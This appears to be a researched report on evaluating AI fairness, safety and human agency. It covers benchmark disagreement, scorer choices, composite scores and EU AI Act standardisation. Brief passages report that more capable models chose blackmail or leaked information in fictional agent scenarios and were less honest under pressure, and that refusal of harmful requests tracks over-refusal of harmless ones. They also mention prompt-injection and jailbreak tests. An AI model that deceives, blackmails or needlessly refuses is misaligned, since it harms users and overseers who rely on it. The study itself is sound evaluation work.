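Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. For the two bias tests, the differences are 3, 0, 2, 1 and 2, so Σd² is 18 and ρ is 0.1. For the two reasoning tests, ρ is 0.9.

The bias tests barely agree, which suggests poor convergent validity. Bias test 1 also seems to have poor discriminant validity. Its correlations with the reasoning tests are 0.9 and 0.8, so it may be measuring reasoning instead of bias.

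Five models are far too few for a firm conclusion, though. Two random rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, one time in twelve. Rankings also don't show how strict a test is. Two tests could put the models in the same order even if one rated 10% of their answers unsafe and the other 90%.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues used this approach in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and 39 tested safety, which they took to include bias and privacy. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "refusal". They then dropped four benchmarks on which the top model barely beat the median one, and four on which rankings seemed to depend on whether models formatted their answers as expected. None of the remaining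 48 benchmarks was labelled "human agency".

Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text), many correlations were close to zero or negative. A company could therefore improve its model's fairness ranking just by choosing a different bias benchmark.

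A model's rank on a bias benchmark seems to depend more on how the benchmark is built than on what it is supposed to measure. Some bias benchmarks have separate scores for race and gender, so Desai and colleagues could check whether, for instance, a model's rank on BBQ's gender questions predicts its rank on BBQ's race questions or on another benchmark's gender questions. Correlations between different characteristics within a benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between benchmarks for the same characteristic.

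The researchers also examined the answer formats of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free text matched against a reference answer, and free text judged by an AI model. They estimated that a shared format predicts the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared label does (0.138).

When the researchers distinguished only between AI-scored benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer predicted similarity. This second result deserves less weight because every AI-scored benchmark in the comparison measured refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used another format. The data can therefore barely separate the effect of AI scoring from that of measuring refusal.

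Some benchmarks may measure something other than what their names suggest. Accuracy on BBQ, a stereotype benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This makes sense because a model can choose the stereotyped answer either because it is biased or because it fails to notice that the text doesn't identify the right person. Yet BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

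Scores on another fairness test, from the DecodingTrust collection, tracked models' knowledge more than their bias. The model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and the test measures the demographic parity of its predictions. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so get a worse fairness score.

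Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are an exception to this confusion. Their average correlation was −0.42, with higher scores better on both, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A general tendency toward caution could explain both results, so they may not reflect two independent traits. But a refusal score can't substitute for an over-refusal score.

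Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement doesn't prove that benchmarks are badly made, because a safety concept may have several dimensions. They compare this to the Apgar score for assessing newborns, which adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" might similarly include using stereotypes, giving some groups worse advice and ignoring differences that matter. If so, evaluators should report several scores under more specific names.

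The main results don't seem to depend on old models. When the researchers analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, eight of their nine main findings held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38, compared with 0.21 among the older ones).

### The same answers under different scorers

Two benchmarks can disagree because they contain different prompts or because they score answers differently. To separate these effects, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored the answers to each of five harm benchmarks' prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers. The benchmarks should be unusually comparable, since they all take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies.

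The researchers tested 13 open models. Four were standard chat models, three had been altered to stop them refusing, and six had extra training, for example in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer. Here are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer taken from | What it looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
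|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Judged by the top figure alone, these models would seem extremely dangerous, but by the bottom figure alone they might seem fairly safe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave nearly every answer the same verdict regardless of the prompts used, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left that scorer out of their comparisons between models.

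Overall, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when only the scorer changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers call this comparison suggestive rather than conclusive. They can't tell whether the scorer's AI model, instructions or threshold for "unsafe" mattered most, because they changed all three together.

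JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, was the most consistent across sets of prompts. Scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its developers had selected partly for toxic wording. Such wording can lead to an answer that is unpleasant but gives no practical help, and scorers treat these answers differently.

A strict scorer may raise every model's unsafe rate without changing their order, and the rankings were fairly stable for the safest and least safe models. Gemma 2, one of the standard models, was always among the three safest. But in the middle of the rankings, one finance model's rank varied by nine places. That is a problem for buyers, who can easily rule out the worst models and need the test mainly to choose among the rest.

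Agreement also depended on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The figures are average correlations between model rankings. Different benchmarks agreed well on fraud, but on privacy a model's rank depended much more on which benchmark the evaluator used. Scorers disagreed, for example, about answers that explained how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some counted a substantial explanation as unsafe, while others counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave step-by-step instructions. Some also flagged answers in which the model refused but then discussed a sensitive topic.

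The 0.842 agreement on fraud is less impressive than it looks. Model rankings for fraud matched rankings for quite different harms almost as closely, so the fraud scores may mostly reflect how willing each model is to answer anything. Including models altered to stop refusing probably increased this effect, because these models tend to do badly in every category.

The four standard models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. The study doesn't show whether larger models would give more or fewer borderline answers.

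### Whether safety scores measure capability

Researchers had earlier suggested that safety tests might be measuring general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score. They then correlated this score with safety benchmark scores, which they arranged so that higher always meant safer.

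| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Finding the answer | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, answer not in the text | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
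| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the tests in the top three rows look like more capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

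A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. A model that gives fewer false medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. But its developer shouldn't present the improvement as evidence of safety work, since a larger model might have improved just as much without any.

Desai and colleagues later found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was only 0.04, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure and scores this separately from whether they know the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing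 power and honesty.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined agents and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They behaved less safely in fictional scenarios, where they were more likely to choose blackmail or leak information (−0.44). Capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks (0.08). In a larger set of about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 for safety in the fictional scenarios and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, so the results depend on which models an evaluator includes.

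Tests that can be passed with knowledge or careful reading tend to favour capable models, whereas tests of conduct often don't. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular safety test tracks capability still has to check it with current models.

### Why tests disagree and what standards could fix

Tests of the same criterion may disagree because they measure different concepts under one name, because they measure one concept in different ways, or because of noise. A weak correlation alone isn't enough to identify the cause, and each cause needs a different remedy.

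Agent-safety benchmarks often measure different concepts under the same name. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B ranked first on AgentHarm, where models score well if they don't complete harmful tasks. It ranked 17th on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions planted in its data, and last at recognising harmless records of agents' actions as harmless. These results don't contradict each other. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a small model might do well partly because it is incompetent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no overall agreement between four agent-safety benchmarks' rankings of 12 newer models.

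A standard could remove much of this confusion by requiring separate names and scores for different behaviours. Tests that target the same behaviour can agree well. AgentHarm's rankings correlated at 0.72 with those from another test of compliance with harmful requests, after adjustment for capability, although the uncertainty was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

Standardisation is harder when people disagree about the concept being measured. If one community considers an explanation of surveillance methods useful and another considers it dangerous, a standard can be based on one view or require a score for each. The first option would make the scores agree without resolving the disagreement between the communities.

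Disagreement between tests is easiest to fix by standardisation when the tests measure one concept with different instruments. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On questions testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the models avoided it in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 avoided it more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57% to 42%) but less often in open-ended answers (60% to 75%). On the bias benchmark BBQ, the average score was 94.3% in multiple choice and 99.2% in open-ended form. An AI model scored the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones, so the gaps could come from the format, the scorer or both.

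A standard that specified the questions, format, scorer and threshold would remove most such disagreements. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that evaluators at least publish the full scoring set-up, including the version of the AI model used as a scorer, and show whether their conclusions hold under reasonable changes to it. They also recommend regularly checking scorers against current models' answers, because a scorer that worked well on short refusals may misjudge long, hedged ones.

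However, choosing a scorer often means choosing a definition. For example, a scorer that marks any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe uses a different definition of harm from one that marks only specific harmful details as unsafe. A standards body therefore couldn't treat the choice as purely technical.

A standard could also make everyone use the same flawed measure. R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model finds with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. If every evaluator adopted this score, their results would agree, but they would all rank that program above models that can distinguish some safe records from unsafe ones.

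Noise is the remaining cause, and in small samples it can look like a real relationship. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records, which suggested a trade-off between avoiding harm and being overcautious. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction.

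Noise also determines how models rank when their scores are very close. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on one safety benchmark, so a few answers could move a model many places in the ranking.

Averaging several benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a reliable score. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was based on only six models, and its confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from almost worthless to quite dependable.

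Standards can reduce noise by requiring more test items, repeated runs and confidence intervals, but they can't eliminate it. Suppose two models give unsafe answers to 20% and 22% of prompts in the long run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 6,500 prompts per model, or fewer if both models answered the same prompts. With 100 prompts each, the evaluator should report that the test can't tell them apart.

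## Combining the criteria into one verdict

An employer that needs one hiring tool has to turn several test results into a single choice. Suppose it compares two invented systems, X and Y, on three scores from 0 to 1. Fairness is the impact ratio between women and men, safety is the share of manipulated CVs that the system catches, and agency is the share of rejected test applicants who manage to contest the result. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

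composite = w₁ × fairness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × agency, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

| | Fairness | Safety | Agency | Equal weights | 60% on safety, 20% on each other | Floor of 0.65 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Fails on safety |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.80 | Fails on fairness |

X scores higher with equal weights, Y scores higher when safety gets 60% of the weight, and the employer buys neither if every criterion has to reach 0.65. If fairness and agency share the remaining weight equally, Y overtakes X once safety gets more than 40%.

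### Rescaling, averages and floors

Test results often come in different units, such as error rates or days to answer an appeal, so evaluators have to rescale them before averaging. One common method gives the worst system on each criterion a 0 and the best a 1, which can change the winner. With 45% of the weight on safety and 27.5% on each of fairness and agency, Y wins on the original scores, 0.76 to 0.74. After rescaling, X wins, 0.55 to 0.45, because its small lead on agency becomes the same size, before weighting, as Y's large lead on safety.

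Equal scores on a shared scale can mean different things. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) puts 46 tests of language models on a scale from 0 to 1. One test measures how closely a model's judgements about privacy correlate with people's, with the correlation rescaled from its usual range of −1 to 1. A model whose judgements were unrelated to people's would therefore get 0.5, whereas 0.5 on a test of accuracy means that half the answers were right.

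An average lets a good score make up for a bad one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, reduces this effect. A system with scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.46. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that neither average guarantees a minimum score on any criterion. It recommends fixed minimum requirements, with both kinds of average only as secondary summaries.

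*AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, mixes the two approaches. It adds up ten weighted scores but caps the total at 30 out of 100 if security or either of two other critical scores is 29.9 or lower. Suppose all ten scores have equal weight and an agent scores 95 on everything except security. Its total is 88.5 with a security score of 30.0 but only 30 with a security score of 29.9, even though a 0.1-point difference in security could easily be chance.

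Floors therefore need to allow for measurement error. If X's safety score of 0.6 came from 100 manipulated CVs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.69, so X's true score might meet the floor of 0.65. The employer could test more CVs, or require the lower end of the interval to meet the floor.

Composite scores are uncertain too. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) recommends publishing the correlations between the components, because they affect the composite's margin of error. If X's three scores each had a standard error of 0.05, the margin for their average would be about ±0.06 if the errors were independent and ±0.08 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Both margins are larger than X's lead of 0.03.

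### How real schemes reach a verdict

To pass Germany's voluntary MISSION KI standard, from November 2025, a system must reach a minimum grade on every criterion; the standard doesn't weight the criteria. It is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it isn't aimed at hiring software. The OECD's catalogue entry *MISSION KI* describes the procedure. An organisation first describes its system and rates the use's need for protection on each criterion as high, moderate or low. It then grades the system from A to D on detailed points under six headings, including non-discrimination, reliability and human oversight, and supports the grades with documents and technical tests. The minimum grade is an A where the need for protection is high.

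Under this rule, excellent reliability can't compensate for discrimination. But the organisation assesses itself, so it can lower its own pass mark by rating its need for protection as moderate instead of high. External checks are optional, and the German engineering association VDE offers assessments. A pass means the organisation's measures appear appropriate, but the standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

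An earlier VDE specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), provides a way to describe products on five values, including fairness and reliability, using levels from A to G. It leaves companies, users or governments to decide what minimum to require. Most of the project group came from universities and companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, so businesses that make or use AI helped choose what to assess.

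*AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the Swiss certification company CertX and presented at SAIA 2024, a symposium on AI assessment. The applicant rates the system's risk as minimal, limited or high, and the certifier verifies the rating, which determines how rigorous the assessment will be. The certifier then checks a list of objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance". For example, to meet the objective of defining performance metrics, the applicant chooses suitable metrics, states the expected performance and justifies the choice. Evidence can be development processes, documents or technical test results.

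| Part of the scheme | Objectives | Means of compliance | Share of all means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 36 | 105 | 40% |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 | 25% |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 | 20% |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 | 7% |
| General | 5 | 14 | 5% |
| Safety | 2 | 6 | 2% |

Forster and colleagues describe no weights or overall score. If a certifier reported the percentage of means an applicant had fulfilled, reliability would get 40% of the weight and safety 2%, because the scheme lists more means of checking reliability. Fairness would get none, because the researchers planned to add it later. They note that it has no universally accepted metrics. They tried their methods on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites.

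*Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, by De Santis and Esposito, includes a hospital case that reaches a verdict without a composite score. The software in the case advises clinicians on patients' health risks. The evaluation combines a fundamental rights impact assessment with ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. It identifies the rights at stake, mainly privacy and non-discrimination, and rates the severity and likelihood of harm. It then pairs each requirement with an indicator and a source of evidence. For human oversight, one indicator is the median time between the software's recommendation and the clinician's recorded response, taken from dashboard logs.

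In simulations of a heavy workload, this delay exceeded acceptable limits. Explanations of unusual recommendations were incomplete, and clinicians could not record why they had overridden a recommendation. The verdict was "acceptable with conditions". The conditions included logging overrides, monitoring fairness and defining when to return to an earlier version of the software.

This verdict is more useful to the hospital than an average would be, because it shows what needs fixing. But it is hard to check, because De Santis and Esposito publish neither the measured delay nor the limit, and report no fairness score even though non-discrimination was a main concern. They acknowledge that the choice of indicators relies on expert interpretation. The delay is also a poor measure of oversight by itself, since a doctor who instantly accepted every recommendation would get an excellent result.

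*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) offers a method for people who are unsure how to weight the criteria. The user states roughly which criteria matter most and how confident they are. A computer then draws thousands of sets of weights that reflect those answers, and a system's score is the percentage of draws in which it has the highest weighted average. If every combination of weights were equally likely, X would score 62.5% and Y 37.5%.

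Steinle's method accepts whatever benchmark results the user supplies and sets no minimum scores, so X could win even if its safety were unacceptable. It also gives no credit for coming second. In a test on 21 older language models, ERNIE had the second-highest average score but got 0.0% from Steinle's method.

### Trade-offs and synergies

The choice of weights would hardly matter if systems that did well on one criterion did well on all of them. Deniz and colleagues checked whether this was true of 121 language models, with tests grouped into nine areas.

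| Areas compared | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting misleading changes to a prompt; coping with unfamiliar styles | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| Avoiding made-up facts; writing secure code | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Handling harmful requests safely; protecting privacy | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Handling harmful requests safely; answering harmless ones | −0.22 | −0.40 to −0.02 |
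| Resisting jailbreaks; answering harmless requests | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 |

The strongest trade-off, between resisting jailbreaks and readily answering harmless requests, is fairly weak. The correlation of −0.39 means that differences in one account for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Privacy had little relationship with most other areas, and its correlations averaged 0.13 in absolute value.

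A model's safety and fairness scores can differ widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks but 62.7 for fairness, whereas Gemma 4 31B scored 73.6 and 79.0. Within safety, models can also do worse on discrimination than on other categories. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models, which developers use to score answers when training other models. Discrimination was the weakest safety category for four of them, with accuracies from 0.764 to 0.857. The same models reached at least 0.905 on hazardous information.

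Reliability doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that evaluate call-centre staff. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same judgement every time the researchers repeated a case, but changed 10.57% of its judgements in the counterfactual fairness test. A composite score that included both results could make a consistently biased model look reasonably trustworthy.

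Numbers for human agency are much scarcer. Neither the *aiXamine* tests nor the two sets of benchmarks that Steinle used include it. De Santis and Esposito describe one trade-off that affects oversight, in which more detailed logs make a system easier to audit but can slow down the people supervising it. They don't report how large this effect is.

A negative correlation across models doesn't prove that developers must sacrifice one criterion to improve another. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that models of cause and effect could ease conflicts between fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability by excluding misleading patterns in the data while still using informative ones. The paper acknowledges that researchers have barely explored this use of causal methods.

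### One score or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that a profile of separate scores leaves the buyer to weigh the criteria. Fifteen models with nine scores each give a buyer 135 numbers to compare. The buyer could discard every model that another one beats on all criteria, but Steinle found that this left 11 of 21 models in one set and 7 of 8 in another. To choose among the rest, the buyer has to decide which criteria matter most, often without writing the weights down. A published formula at least lets other people criticise the weights. A single score is also easier to explain to a manager who has little time to approve a purchase.

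However, a single score can make an arbitrary ranking look objective. Deniz and colleagues ranked their 15 best models using six sets of weights, for uses such as healthcare, programming and customer service. Four models came first under at least one set, and switching between sets reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o ranked first with one set and 14th with another. But when they used 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the top four models under equal weights came first in 82% of cases. A composite score therefore seems better at separating strong models from weak ones than at choosing among the strongest.

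Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because the result depends on how the designers divide up the criteria. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents with physical bodies, has 22 adjustable weights and defends equal weighting as a neutral default. In *aiXamine*, three of the nine areas concern what a model refuses, so equal weights give refusal 33% of the total and fairness 11%. If fairness were split into two areas and all ten areas were weighted equally, refusal would get 30% and fairness 20%.

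A criterion that isn't measured has no weight in the combined verdict. Fairness was less developed than accuracy, robustness and explainability in SAFE AI, a framework for scoring financial AI systems, so *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes a fairness metric for it. Voluntary labels also differ in which criteria they cover. Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026) sets out the principles behind a "Trustworthy AI" seal, which include economic viability and digital sovereignty as well as fairness and human oversight.

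More elaborate formulas still depend on these choices. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* adapts algorithms for ranking web pages, in which trust spreads along links from items that people have marked as trusted. In its hypothetical example, the same system scores 0.18 for accuracy when the assessor marks accuracy and reliability as trusted, but 0 when the assessor marks fall-back plans and reliability instead.

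Ferrario accepts that weights will vary with the use and the designer, and wants designers to declare and justify them in a standard format so that auditors can compare them. Fixing the weights before testing, as the paper on financial documents recommends, would also prevent a vendor from choosing the set that favours its product.

The most defensible approach is to publish the full profile, use floors to exclude unacceptable systems, and use a composite only to rank the rest. The floors should differ by criterion, because an impact ratio of 0.65 and a 65% chance of catching a manipulated CV are not equally serious. The people affected should help set the floors, since job applicants may care more about fairness and appeals than the employer does. In the hiring example, the employer could ask X's vendor to catch more manipulated CVs and Y's vendor to reduce the gap between women and men,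 then retest both systems.

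## Standardised assessment in law

An employer that sets its own minimum scores for fairness, safety and agency can set them as low as it likes. Laws and technical standards can remove some of these choices from the organisations that build and use AI systems. The number they remove varies widely, because people use "standardised" both for assessments that only use agreed definitions and for those that include an official test with a pass mark.

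### What a standard can fix

A standard can fix the vocabulary, the reporting, the process, the test method or the pass mark. For a hiring tool, these might look as follows:

| What the standard fixes | What everyone must do | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Mean the same thing by "bias" | Whether anyone looks for it |
| Reporting | Publish selection rates for women and men | Which applicants the data include |
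| Process | Check for bias before release and after each update | Which metric they use |
| Test method | Calculate the impact ratio for last year's applicants | What result is acceptable |
| Pass mark | Reach an impact ratio of 0.8 | How the tool treats groups that nobody compared |

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish many AI standards. ISO/IEC 22989 covers vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 covers process, such as who is responsible for AI in an organisation and how the organisation assesses risks. Two companies could both follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still measure bias with different formulas.

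ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias, describes several fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equalised odds, but doesn't recommend one over the others. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, includes methods for proving mathematically that small changes to an input won't change the output. Both can help an evaluator pick a test method, but neither sets a minimum acceptable result.

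Pass marks are uncommon in standardised assessment. The US four-fifths rule came close to being one, although officials treated it as a rule of thumb. Germany's MISSION KI standard sets minimum grades, but organisations grade themselves.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

Most technical standards are voluntary and have no special legal status. In the EU, however, companies that follow a harmonised standard get a legal advantage. A European standards body writes each harmonised standard at the European Commission's request to support a particular law.

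The standardisation process begins with a request, and the current one for high-risk AI is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It is addressed to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, and covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Several of these concern safety. Fairness is covered mainly under data, as in the AI Act, and has no area of its own. Human agency is covered mainly under human oversight.

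CEN and CENELEC then draft the standards. They may build on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act's aims. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't part of the harmonised set because, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the standard didn't completely match the Act's final text. Each harmonised standard must include an annex that shows which legal requirements its clauses cover and which they leave out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a call for more openness in the drafting process.

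When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the request and the law. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Systems that conform to the standard then have what the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls a presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that these systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that they don't. A provider can comply with the law without using the standard, but it then has to justify its own methods.

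The presumption of conformity is only as informative as the standard behind it. If a standard on bias let each provider choose its own metric, two hiring tools could both benefit from the presumption even though one satisfied demographic parity and the other didn't.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. Article 43 of the AI Act specifies whether the assessment must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to assess conformity.

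| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, lending, grading and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

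Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, even if no harmonised standard exists. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares the tool's technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that the tool's development and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The provider can choose the fairness metric, run the test and decide whether the result is acceptable, although authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

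A notified body would reduce this conflict of interest, but without a shared test method and pass mark, verdicts from different notified bodies might not be comparable.

A provider that substantially modifies a system must reassess it, unless the provider planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. This rule resembles Ferrario's view that unplanned changes to a system's commitments create a different system.

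The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, clarifies that if software that ranks emergency patients, a listed use, is also a medical device, its provider follows the medical device procedure. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, and the regulation clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't remove that option.

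The amendment also deals with a possible shortage of assessors. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, notified bodies approved under certain product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws without separate approval under the AI Act. That period ends about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, so bodies that want to continue will need the separate approval.

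### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission first requested AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After they missed it, a June 2025 request replaced the original and gave them until 31 August, less than ten weeks later. They also missed the second deadline.

By October 2026 one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act was in place, EN 18286 on quality management. European Parliament Research described the rest as still under development. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

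EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers how AI providers in any sector should set up and maintain a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that it turns legal requirements into processes that can be checked, including measures on risk management, human oversight and data quality. If a company follows the standard, its quality management is presumed to comply with the Act, but this presumption doesn't extend to whether its hiring tool is unbiased or accurate, or whether recruiters can oversee it effectively.

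The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing and work to set up national authorities and assessment procedures was delayed. It moved the rules for listed uses such as hiring back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products back a year, to 2 August 2028.

The EU's final text of this amendment dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, the date in its official title, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. European Parliament Research dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, which appears to be a mistake.

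The postponement gives CEN and CENELEC more time, but they could miss the new dates too. The June 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends or replaces it. If the remaining standards are still missing in December 2027, providers of hiring tools will have to assess themselves without the presumption of conformity. Providers of biometric systems will then need a notified body unless the Commission has issued its own specifications.

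The amendment also calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. Those standards should build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which don't exist yet. The amendment lets small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management rules in a simplified way that was previously open only to the very smallest companies.

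The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026. It refers companies to the Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. But the Code can't provide a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows it has less legal certainty than one that follows a harmonised standard.

### Whether the European standards will set pass marks

The standards on bias, robustness and oversight are unfinished, so the Commission's request for them is the best guide to how specific they will be. The request requires the standards to cover every element of the corresponding rules in the Act, which contain no numerical thresholds. It does not require them to set a pass mark in any of the three areas, and they must include testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable".

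The request goes further on accuracy. Providers must choose and declare accuracy metrics and levels, and measure and validate them reliably. Where justified, CEN and CENELEC should also provide metrics for measuring the accuracy of certain kinds of system against "suitably defined levels". This could lead to a minimum accuracy level for software that reads X-rays, for example, though the request does not require one.

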